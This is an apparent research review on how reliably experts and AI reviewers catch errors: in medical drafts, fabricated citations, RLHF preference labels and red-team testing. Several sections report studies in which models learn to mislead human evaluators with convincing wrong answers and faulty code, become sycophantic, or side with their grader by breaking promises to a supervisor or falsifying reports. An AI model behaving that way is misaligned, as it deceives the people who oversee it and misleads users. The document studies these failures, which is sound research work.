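In a 2025 study, Biro and colleagues planted errors in AI-drafted patient messages and asked physicians to review the messages. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught about a quarter to a third of the factual errors and a similar share of the omissions. Fox and colleagues do not give the physicians' false positive rate, so it is unclear whether the physicians could have caught more errors simply by flagging more messages.

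The table compares this with two other results that Fox and colleagues collected and with the result from Dong and colleagues.

| Reviewers | What they had to find | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | Errors and omissions in AI-drafted patient messages | About 25% to 33% |
| Clinicians with the source document | Omitted information | 50% |
| 12 radiologists | Missing words that a reader could notice from the text alone | 62% on average |
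| 12 people with teaching experience | Wrong scores from an AI judge | 44% |

The tasks differ too much to rank the professions. Results also varied widely within one profession, where individual radiologists caught between 42% and 92% of the errors.

Dong and colleagues studied reviewers of EduPanel, an AI system that scores teaching videos. They recruited 12 people with teaching experience from universities in Taiwan, who rated 12 videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, said how much they agreed, and could change their own scores. Dong and colleagues had altered some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They told the experts that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had tampered with it.

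The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct scores. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. A four-point error is the largest the scale allows, giving the worst possible score to something that deserved the best, or the reverse, and experts missed almost half of these. Some who missed errors may have had doubts, since a neutral answer counted as a miss. The experts reported whether they agreed with the scores, not how confident they were, so the result doesn't show that they were overconfident.

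The experts rarely changed their own scores. They revised 21% of them after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a correct AI score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often notice a problem without revising anything. This can be right, because an expert who has already given a fair score should keep it when she sees that the AI's score is wrong. Only 17% of the revisions that followed planted errors moved towards the error. Changing nothing would be more dangerous for a physician reviewing a message drafted by AI, because the AI's wording reaches the patient unless the physician changes it.

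One video also contained an error that nobody had planted. Its explanation had cells copying their DNA in prophase I, a stage of the cell division called meiosis, but they do so earlier, in interphase. EduPanel flagged the mistake, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. One commented that they did not know enough biology to judge it. The others may not have known enough either, since Dong and colleagues recruited people for their teaching experience and the videos covered four subjects.

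### Fabricated references and court cases

Language models sometimes cite publications that don't exist, or attach the wrong authors to real ones. Many invented references have passed expert review, even though anyone can usually check whether a publication exists with a quick search.

*Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) analyses 100 fabricated citations in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. Three to five expert reviewers had read each paper. GPTZero, a company that sells AI-detection tools, found the citations by scanning 4,841 accepted papers with its own software, and its staff then checked each citation.

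Other fields have the same problem. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) examined everything published in 2024 and 2025 at three major conferences on language technology for *HalluCitation Matters*. They found nearly 300 papers with at least one fabricated reference, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 fabricated references in 14 papers on computing education. One reference gave a real title and the right conference but listed entirely the wrong authors. Those listed were all prominent scholars in the field, so the reference would have looked plausible to an expert who knew their names.

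These counts of fabricated citations are uncertain. GPTZero found fabricated citations in about 1% of the NeurIPS papers it scanned. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites another study that found at least two likely fabrications in about 5% of papers at NeurIPS and a security conference that year. The second figure is much higher even though it includes only papers with at least two likely fabrications, so the two studies must have differed in what they could find or in what they counted as fabricated.

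Like famous forgeries, these cases can't provide a catch rate, because nobody counted the fabricated references that reviewers caught. The reviewers weren't necessarily careless by the standards of their job. According to *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), NeurIPS tells reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments but not to verify every line. A fabricated reference in a list of 60 may not affect the paper's results.

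An invented authority matters more in court, where a judge can base a decision on it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a lawyer filed a brief citing cases that a chatbot had made up. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, neither the lawyer who filed the invented cases nor the trial court caught them, and the court relied on them in its order. The Georgia Court of Appeals threw out the order in June 2025. Naito describes both cases and notes that courts have since issued a growing number of decisions about fabricated authorities.

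### Why reviewers miss errors

Naito discusses several causes in a paper on how institutions can keep up with AI output. The evidence is much more direct for some than for others.

Fluent writing may make errors harder to notice, because people tend to judge a statement true when it is easy to read. Language models write fluently whether or not they are right, so the quality of their prose is a poor guide to its accuracy. Most of the evidence for this tendency concerns how people judge statements in general. A direct test would be to give experts the same errors in polished and clumsy drafts.

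Reviewers may also show automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Naito cites evidence that trust in AI is a major cause of this bias, and that explaining the AI's output to people has often failed to reduce it. The experts in the EduPanel study missed more than half of the planted errors even though they had been warned. But in other experiments Naito cites, people thought the same text was less accurate when it carried an AI label, whether or not the text was true.

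Some trust in a system is also reasonable. The experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points after they saw EduPanel's unaltered scores. This overstates the benefit, because the researcher who set the correct scores had consulted EduPanel's comments. Measured against scores based only on the experts' own ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since no group rated the videos twice without AI.

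The best evidence about time pressure comes from patent offices, where examiners get fewer hours for each application when they are promoted. Naito cites a study that found that after promotion, examiners search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. This is direct evidence about experts doing their normal work, although promotion may change other parts of the job too.

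People tend to miss things that rarely appear. In experiments by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), cited by Naito, people searching images often missed rare targets. Reading a document is a different task, but the same problem could easily affect it, because someone who has found nothing wrong in hundreds of outputs has little reason to read the next one slowly. Naito gives one estimate that AI summaries of clinical material contain invented information in 1.5% of cases and omissions in 3.5%.

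If this effect applies to documents, most planted-error studies overestimate how many errors experts catch in ordinary work. About one in four of the EduPanel scores used to measure detection was a planted error. Routinely adding planted errors to real work would measure how many of them reviewers miss, and would also make errors less rare.

### When one output in a hundred is flawed

Suppose an AI system produces 10,000 outputs, 100 of them are flawed, and a reviewer reads them all and catches a third of the flawed ones. Naito's formula gives the number that get through:

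undetected errors = *Vp*(1 − *d*)

A reviewer misses *V* × *p* × (1 − *d*) flawed outputs, where *V* is the number of outputs, *p* is the share that are flawed, and *d* is the share of flawed outputs that she catches. If 1% of 10,000 outputs are flawed and she catches a third of those, she misses 10,000 × 0.01 × (1 − 1/3), or about 67. If she removes the 33 she catches and raises no false alarms, the share of flawed outputs falls only from 1% to 0.67%.

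False alarms make the work less efficient. If the reviewer also flags 10% of the 9,900 sound outputs, the rate at which experts in the EduPanel study flagged correct scores, she will raise 990 false alarms along with her 33 catches. Only about 3% of her flags will be right, and a colleague who has to check them may soon stop taking them seriously.

A second reviewer helps if the two make their mistakes independently. Each would miss two thirds of the flawed outputs, so both would miss four ninths, or about 44 of the 100. Five independent reviewers would all miss about 13. But extra reviewers can't correct a mistake they all make.

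Reviewers may also not have time to read every output carefully. At ten minutes each, 10,000 outputs take 1,667 hours. A reviewer with 500 hours could read 3,000 of them properly and catch about ten of the 100 errors, or spend three minutes on each of the 10,000 and probably catch fewer than a third of the errors. In the second case, an organisation could truthfully say that an expert had reviewed every output, but the review would protect users less than that suggests.

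### Experts who rejected AI research

Experts sometimes find serious faults in AI work easily. Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the central questions of two research papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model receives data unlike the data it was built for. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each paper, and access to specialised chips for experiments. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version.

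The reviewers scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections, and rated their own confidence 4 and 5 out of 5. The first paper's reviewer thought the writing was so heavily qualified that it often hid what the agent had done. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the second paper, objected that the agent had tested a few possible signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work.

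These reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they knew which experiments would have been convincing. Conference reviewers have less time and often less relevant knowledge. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees judge the same sample of papers, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

The experiment doesn't show how well the authors can tell good AI research from bad. It included only two papers, both authors knew that an AI had written them, and each might have preferred their own approach to the question. It also had no sound paper for comparison, so someone who rejected all AI research on principle would have given the same verdicts. Kirgis and colleagues make this point about the AI reviewer that each agent used to check its drafts. The reviewer raised many of the same faults as the authors and never recommended acceptance, but two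 bad papers were not enough to show whether it was judging quality or rejecting everything.

### AI reviewers and missing information

Litvak gave AI systems a harder test than two clear rejections. He planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers and had another AI model check whether the systems' comments identified them. The table shows five of the results.

| System | Errors caught out of 100 | Comments made |
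|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high reasoning | 71 | 512 |
| GPT-5.5, no reasoning | 66 | 704 |
| Refine.ink | 57 | 305 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42 | 203 |
| Reviewer3 | 30 | 125 |

The systems often missed different errors, so together they caught 93. No person took the test, so this does not show that AI reviewers are better than experts. Litvak also did not measure false positives. Some of the best system's 512 comments may have identified real faults in the original papers, and others may have been wrong. The 11 systems in his ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. Many would be duplicates, but someone would still have to sort through them to find the additional errors.

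All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. For one of them, Litvak removed from a paper the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and reported all their measures. Without those statements, a reader can't rule out that the researchers ran many analyses and reported only the ones that worked.

Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI systems that check medical notes. Eight versions of an AI judge each scored a flawed note and an error-free copy of it. The judges gave the flawed note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50% to 63% of the time when one had been omitted. Guessing would give 50%. Fox and colleagues suggest that an omission leaves the judge nothing to check. They got better results by having a model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. One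 version of this method caught 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones.

The physicians in the study by Biro and colleagues caught omissions about as often as other errors. But they caught few of either, so people can't be relied on to find what the machines miss.

Comparing people and machines is harder when nobody planted the errors. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, clinicians found errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the same notes. The clinicians may have missed most of the errors, the automated reviewer may have raised many false alarms, or the two may have had different standards for what counts as an error.

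For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms that human and AI reviewers had made of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct and important, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards 60.0% of the time, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewers, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported.

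The comparison somewhat favours the AI reviewers. Kim and colleagues limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper and told them to quote evidence, while the human reviewers had written an average of nine for a journal editor, without knowing how anyone would score their criticisms. The study can't show what share of the faults reviewers caught, because nobody knows how many the papers contained.

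About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had raised. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers. Some of this difference may arise because editors often choose human reviewers with different specialities. Adding an AI reviewer to a human panel could therefore uncover new problems, but replacing the panel with several AI reviewers would probably reduce the range of problems found.

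## What judges' errors do to models trained on human feedback

An error that a reviewer misses in a document usually harms only that document, but if developers use the reviewer's verdict as training data, the verdict can affect every answer the model gives afterwards. The outcome depends largely on whether judges make the same mistakes, because different mistakes tend to cancel out.

### From a verdict to a trained model

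Suppose a doctor compares two answers to a question about chest pain and prefers the second. The reward model that developers fit to many such choices gives each answer a score, *r*. Developers usually turn scores into predictions with the Bradley–Terry formula:

*P*(*A* beats *B*) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−(*r_A* − *r_B*)))

If both answers have the same score, the formula predicts that judges will choose each one half the time. If A scores one point more than B, it predicts that they will choose A 73% of the time, and a gap of 2.2 points gives 90%. The formula is the Plackett–Luce model for a flight of two wines, with *e*^*r* as each wine's strength.

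Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the judges' recorded choices most probable. A high score therefore indicates that judges would probably choose the answer, whether or not it is right.

The developers then adjust the original model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the result for an idealised model that training can adjust perfectly:

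new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × *e*^(*βr*)

The constant *β* measures the pressure to raise scores. If an answer scores one point more than its rival, the ratio of its probability to the rival's grows by a factor of about 2.7 when *β* is 1 and about 148 when *β* is 5.

### Random mistakes weaken the signal

Suppose that careful judges would choose answer A over answer B with probability *p*, but slips of attention flip a share *e* of the labels at random. The developers will then see A win with probability

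observed preference = *e* + (1 − 2*e*)*p*

Suppose judges would prefer answer A to answer B 90% of the time if they made no errors, but errors reverse 20% of their choices at random. A then wins only 74% of the recorded comparisons, and the gap between the two answers' Bradley–Terry scores falls from 2.2 to about 1.05. A reward model trained on these comparisons still ranks A above B, but by about half as much.

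More labels can make up for this, as long as fewer than half are flipped. When *e* is 0.2 and the two answers are close in quality, developers need about 2.8 times as many labels to tell which answer judges prefer. If they knew *e*, they could also recover the original preference by reversing the formula: (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 0.9.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, flipped labels in a public set of preference data and trained two kinds of reward model on the result. Flipping 16% of the labels halved the smaller model's average score gap between chosen and rejected answers, while the larger model's gap halved at 33%. Developers could easily miss this damage because they often check how frequently a reward model's ranking of a pair matches the human label, and flipping 10% of the labels reduced that figure by less than one percentage point.

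The formula assumes that slips are equally common on every pair, but people probably make more of them on close calls. Slips on close calls also did far more harm in Wu's tests. Flipping the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact.

Wu also tested how firmly people hold such preferences. Fifty online participants compared pairs of AI answers and then explained their choices. In 200 cases, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant compared explanations of why Lucifer is called the morning star and picked one that mentioned the planet Venus. When the page instead showed the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, the participant praised its accuracy.

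This suggests that a fluent explanation is poor evidence of a firm preference. It does not mean that 91% of the labels were wrong, because the swap came after the choice and participants could no longer see both answers. The participants were also not experts, who might better remember which answer they had chosen in their own field.

### Shared mistakes grow under optimisation

Collecting more labels does not remove a bias that judges share, even when they work separately. Shared working conditions could create such a bias. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters who work under stress for long periods may start to reward different answers. If stress pushes most of them in the same direction, averaging their labels will not remove the shift. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis, but nobody has yet measured the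 effect.

Shapira and colleagues analyse a better-documented bias, towards answers that agree with the user. The tendency of models to give such answers even when the user is wrong is known as sycophancy. Suppose raters choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 60% of the time. The Bradley–Terry score gap is then about 0.41 points. Suppose also that the model agrees with such mistakes 30% of the time before training. The formula for the trained model gives these results:

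| Optimisation pressure (*β*) | Answers that agree with the mistake |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 39% |
| 2 | 49% |
| 5 | 76% |
| 10 | 96% |

The reward model matches the raters' preference in every row. Optimisation turns a mild preference into something the trained model does almost every time. The effect is small when the original model almost never gives answers that agree with the mistake, because training has few such answers to reinforce.

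Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favor answers that agree with a user's mistake. They added a mistaken user belief to each of a set of factual questions, then generated 64 answers per question that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions.

The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward model favoured agreement, but less sycophantic on the majority, where it favoured the truth. The test does not show that raters caused the bias towards agreement. However, Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of human preference data, which found that people were more likely to prefer answers that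 matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness.

They also suggest that the bias is strongest when the person who asked the question rates the answers, since that person may hold the mistaken belief. ChatGPT users rate answers to their own questions with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI explained, as quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had added users' thumbs ratings as a reward and that its changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

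The newsletter Interconnects reported that OpenAI's own testers sensed something was wrong before the release, but the other signals looked good. In this case, the experts' unease was a better guide than the approval of a much larger group of users.

### How training can select for convincing errors

Training can go badly if judges miss some wrong answers, even if they don't prefer them to right ones. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 700 are right, and judges approve 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Training then makes the wrong answers more convincing, so judges approve 60% of them, without making any more answers right.

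| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 665 | 665 |
| Wrong answers approved | 60 | 180 |
| Total approved | 725 (72.5%) | 845 (84.5%) |
| Share of approved answers that are wrong | 8% | 21% |

The model is no more accurate, and its approved answers are less trustworthy, but a developer who tracks only approval will see an improvement of 12 percentage points.

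The change also makes the judges overconfident. A judge who was 92% sure of each approval before the model was trained was well calibrated. If she is still 92% sure afterwards, she is overconfident by 13 percentage points, even though she judges exactly as she did before.

A 60% approval rate for wrong answers is plausible, since physicians missed most of the errors planted in AI-drafted patient messages. But training doesn't always have this effect. In the example, correcting a wrong answer raises its chance of approval from 20% to 95%, more than making it convincing would, so a model that can work out the right answer gains more by giving it. A model that can't work it out can raise its score only by making the wrong answer more persuasive.

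Van Meegeren did something similar when he painted the Italian-influenced Vermeer that Bredius hoped to find. But he knew the picture was fake and set out to deceive, whereas training makes high-scoring features more common, and the model may have no information that its answer is wrong. Training also involves far more feedback than a forger gets, because a reward model can score huge numbers of attempts without a person looking at them. However, developers can test a model on questions with known answers, and nobody could check a newly discovered Vermeer that way.

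### An experiment with human evaluators

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary human-feedback training produces convincing errors. They trained small models on two tasks that had answer keys. In one, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote computer programs.

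The researchers recruited 35 people experienced in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and ten students who knew Python. The evaluators did not know whether an output came from a model before or after training. They had three minutes for each question or ten for each program. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or nearly 4,000 words, which is too long to read properly in three minutes.

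For the questions, the team tried two reward models it had trained, one on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For the programs, the team rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| | Questions, specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
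|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy. With the specific reward, evaluators ended up wrong more often than right. This was not because they spent less time checking. They used the full three minutes on questions both before and after the models were trained, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

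The trained models supported wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests, while an untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but had a mistake that was easier to find.

Evaluators also stated how confident they were that each output was correct. After model training, they expressed 100% confidence in more of the wrong answers to questions. For wrong programs, the increase was mainly at 75% confidence. These figures are weak evidence about calibration because, under the payment scheme for programs, an evaluator who was guessing could expect $5 by claiming certainty but only $2 by admitting doubt. But the scheme was the same before and after training, so it doesn't explain the increase.

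Later work questioned whether the training was typical. For *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original study's code and found that the reward models for the questions never saw the passage, so they could not have recognised a right answer. The model in training saw a passage cut so short that about 86% to 88% of the questions had become unanswerable, so it could not learn to be right. When they repeated the original training, their model chose the same option, A or B, almost every time.

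They then switched to a newer model, let it reason before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. With the newer model but the shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the full passage accounted for most of the improvement.

This is a serious problem for the claim that standard training misleads people. But Chandna and colleagues repeated only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluation. They also found missing information in the programming task, though less of it. The original team replied that they limited the reward model's information deliberately, because real evaluators can't check everything either. That is true of some expert review, but it makes the experiment a test of training under poor supervision. The original team's own results support this interpretation,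 because models rewarded for true correctness became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports that higher approval can come with less honesty. After human-feedback training, the share of a model's responses that got the top rating rose sharply, to more than 80%. On one of the paper's benchmarks, all four kinds of misleading language it measured became more common, including unverified claims and "paltering" (misleading people with true statements). A misleading response is not necessarily wrong, so these results do not show how many more errors the evaluators approved.

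### Models that learn to side with their grader

The models in those experiments could have learned just a few tricks that happened to earn approval. A model that responds to information about what its grader rewards could also earn approval in new situations. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, call this tendency reward-seeking in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). The graders they studied were automated programs that score a model's outputs in training.

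Reward-seeking is hard to see when the grader rewards what the developers want, because a model that follows either one behaves the same way. To separate the two, the researchers trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewarded finishing tasks by any means and OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. The documents described these preferences but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

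Both copies then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although breaking the promise would let them finish the task. The researchers ran this experiment on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, from a training run that included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
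|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what the grader was supposed to reward. It behaved similarly in a second test, where it could succeed by falsifying regulatory reports.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless preferences, such as single or double quotation marks in code. Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European Union law. The results changed much less when the grader wasn't one of the two sides in conflict, which makes it less likely that later versions were just better at absorbing the documents. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

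To check the method, the researchers trained separate models to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model had been trained to please. But on three of four tests, the model trained to please users appeared to side slightly with the grader. The researchers think the original model already leaned that way and the new training was too weak to reverse it. If the method is instead biased towards the grader, the rise during o3's training is still informative, because the same bias would affect every version.

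These models are more like a forger, since they adjusted their work to information about the examiner's taste. No people graded the outputs, so the experiment does not show that models learn to exploit expert judges in the same way, but it makes that possibility more worrying. A reward model is also a grader, and a model that tried to score well with it would have a reason to repeat the experts' mistakes on new subjects.

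### Inconsistent raters and judgements of harm

All of this assumes that raters have a preference for the reward model to learn. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that they often don't, particularly on questions about values. They tested this with two existing sets of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people scored how harmful various requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100.

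The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points, which was true of 19.9% of the pairs in PRISM and 35.7% of those in PluriHarms.

One rater scored the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another gave a harm score of 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's controls, and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. A nuclear engineer might have noticed that the two requests were equivalent, so expertise could reduce this kind of inconsistency.

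The 35.7% figure is probably too high, however. Four of the seven prompt pairs in PluriHarms differed in meaning, so raters had good reason to score them differently. On the three pairs that differed only in wording, 16.7% of people's ratings were more than 30 points apart.

In Ghafouri and colleagues' study, the more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. A reward model trained on the full set would therefore learn a more permissive standard than one trained on the filtered set.

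This doesn't establish that the filtered verdicts are better, because the prompts have no answer key and a consistent rater can be consistently wrong. The link between consistency and severity may also come partly from the scale, since a rater who gave every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent and as severe as possible. Removing raters at random would also flip some close majorities, so inconsistency may not account for the whole 18.6%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would produce better reward models.

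### Correcting the labels or replacing them

Some disagreement between raters is legitimate. If 60% of patients want blunt medical advice and 40% want gentler advice, neither group is mistaken, and a reward model that learns only the majority view will serve the minority badly. Some researchers therefore want models to represent the range of opinion or adapt to each user. These are good ways to handle disagreement between people, but they don't account for why one person would score the same greeting 10 and then 100.

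People can also disagree because they use different criteria, as some wine judges do. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one rater may take to mean informative and another emotionally supportive. Each rater could be consistent, so asking them the same questions again would not reveal the problem.

Developers can also estimate how reliable each rater is and give the better ones more influence. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, assume that every comparison has a hidden true preference *t*, which can be for A, for B or a tie. Their method calculates how probable each possibility is, given the raters' labels:

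*P*(*t* | labels) ∝ *πₜ* Π *Cⱼ*(*t*, *yⱼ*)

*πₜ* is how common *t* is across the data set. *Cⱼ*(*t*, *yⱼ*) is the probability that rater *j* would give the label *yⱼ* if *t* were true, and the formula multiplies these probabilities for all raters. Suppose ties are impossible and A and B are equally likely to be better. Two raters who are right 60% of the time choose A, and one who is right 90% of the time chooses B. The odds in favour of B are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)², or 4 to 1, so the method selects B even though most raters chose A.

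The raters' accuracy is not known in advance, so the method starts with an estimate. It infers the true preferences from that estimate, uses them to re-estimate each rater's accuracy, and repeats until the estimates stop changing. In training, it gives more weight to comparisons on which reliable raters agree, although an evenly split comparison keeps at least half the weight of a unanimous one. Huang and colleagues found that models trained this way did better on alignment benchmarks than models trained with standard methods.

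The method should work well against careless raters, but it can make a shared bias worse. It has no answer key, so it estimates each rater's reliability largely from how well they agree with the others. If eight out of ten raters reward a confident tone and the other two check the facts, it may score the fact-checkers as unreliable. It also needs several ratings of the same comparison, which many developers don't collect.

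Developers can correct for a bias they already know about. Shapira and colleagues propose lowering the score of any answer that agrees with a user's mistake by just enough to stop training from making such answers more common. In the earlier example, a penalty of 0.41 points would keep the rate at 30%. This requires a program that reliably detects such agreement, and a model trained to score well may learn to give answers that the program misjudges.

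AI judges could replace the human raters, but they have their own weaknesses. Wu asked 15 models to choose between two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine almost always noticed the error. But when Wu correctly stated their choice and pressed them to switch, the typical model changed its choice about 91% of the time.

For some tasks, developers can replace almost all human judgement of quality with a program that runs code against tests or checks a mathematical proof. These checks still depend on what their designers included. The trained models in the 2024 experiment wrote faulty programs that passed the easy tests, and the versions of o3 that sided with their grader came from training with automated graders. Developers also still need people to judge short stories, harm and proposals for AI safety research, because they have no comparable check for those.

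## What expert red teams and safety reviewers can establish

Experts may give three kinds of verdict on a model before its developer releases it. A biologist on a red team may decide that an answer is harmful. The team may report that it looked for serious failures and found none. Someone must then decide whether the evidence as a whole supports release. An expert who judges single answers well may still have little basis for the other two verdicts.

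### Agreeing that an output is harmful

Experts can agree almost perfectly about safety when they have exact criteria to check. For *EmbodiSafety* (2026), a benchmark for AI systems that act in the physical world, two experts independently scored 400 responses. They checked whether the system had identified the source of the risk, chosen a suitable next action and, where relevant, asked the right question or stated the right safety limits. Their kappa was between 0.97 and 1.00 on every item. About half the responses passed overall, so the experts could not have agreed this often by passing nearly everything.

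When failures are rare, two experts can agree about almost every output without agreeing about a single failure. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents ask before acting when they should. Two reviewers labelled 200 tool calls, which are instructions that an agent sends to other software. They gave the same verdict on correctness 95.5% of the time, yet their kappa was only 0.17. The formula explains why:

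kappa = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*)

*pₒ* is the share of verdicts that match, and *pₑ* is the share that would match by chance. One reviewer marked 197 calls correct and three uncertain, and the other marked 192 correct and eight incorrect. By chance, they would both approve 0.985 × 0.96, or 94.6%, of the calls. Kappa is therefore (0.955 − 0.946) / (1 − 0.946), or about 0.17. The first reviewer did not mark any calls incorrect, including the eight that the second reviewer did.

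The same two reviewers agreed much more closely on whether a call was safe, with 98.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.79. They disagreed about how to judge the correctness of a call that departed from the expected one but was safer, so the researchers did not rely on the correctness label. Both reviewers worked in the researchers' lab, which probably helped them agree.

Red-teamers often have to judge open-ended answers without a list of what counts as harm, and they probably agree less in these cases. In a study by Ghafouri and colleagues, raters sometimes gave opposite harm scores to requests that meant much the same thing, although they were not chosen for their expertise.

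Experts who agree that an answer is harmful may still not know its uplift, which is how much more harm a person could do with the model's help than without it. A chemist can tell whether a page of instructions is accurate, but not, just by reading it, whether a novice could follow it or could have found the same information in a library.

### What a clean search is worth

A red team that finds a failure has proved that the system can fail. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra for less than three weeks before its release in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), an early version with some safeguards switched off rarely refused the requests in one of SecureBio's tests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused all of them. Versions with the full set of safeguards had refused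 throughout.

The testers found a real weakness, and OpenAI's fix appeared to work on that test. The refusals are harder to interpret because they provide little evidence about requests that nobody tried.

Statisticians can put a number on a clean search if the trials are a random sample of how people will use the system. Suppose the system fails on a share *p* of occasions and reviewers examine *n* of them. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

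*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

If reviewers see no failures in 300 trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1% at 95% confidence. This means that if the true rate were 1% or higher, they would have had at most about a 5% chance of seeing no failures. The probability that the rate is below 1% may not be 95%, because it also depends on what the reviewers had reason to believe before the trials.

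A bound of 1% is not very reassuring for a popular product. A system used a million times a day could fail almost 10,000 times a day and still pass this test. To show that it fails less than once in a million uses, reviewers would need about three million clean trials.

They would also have to notice every failure. If they notice only a share *d*, the bound rises to about 3/(*dn*). The table shows how this and other problems change what 300 clean trials can establish.

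| Assumption | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| Random, independent trials, and reviewers notice every failure | 1.0% |
| Reviewers notice a third of failures | 3.0% |
| Ten versions each of 30 situations, and the system treats all ten alike | 9.5% |
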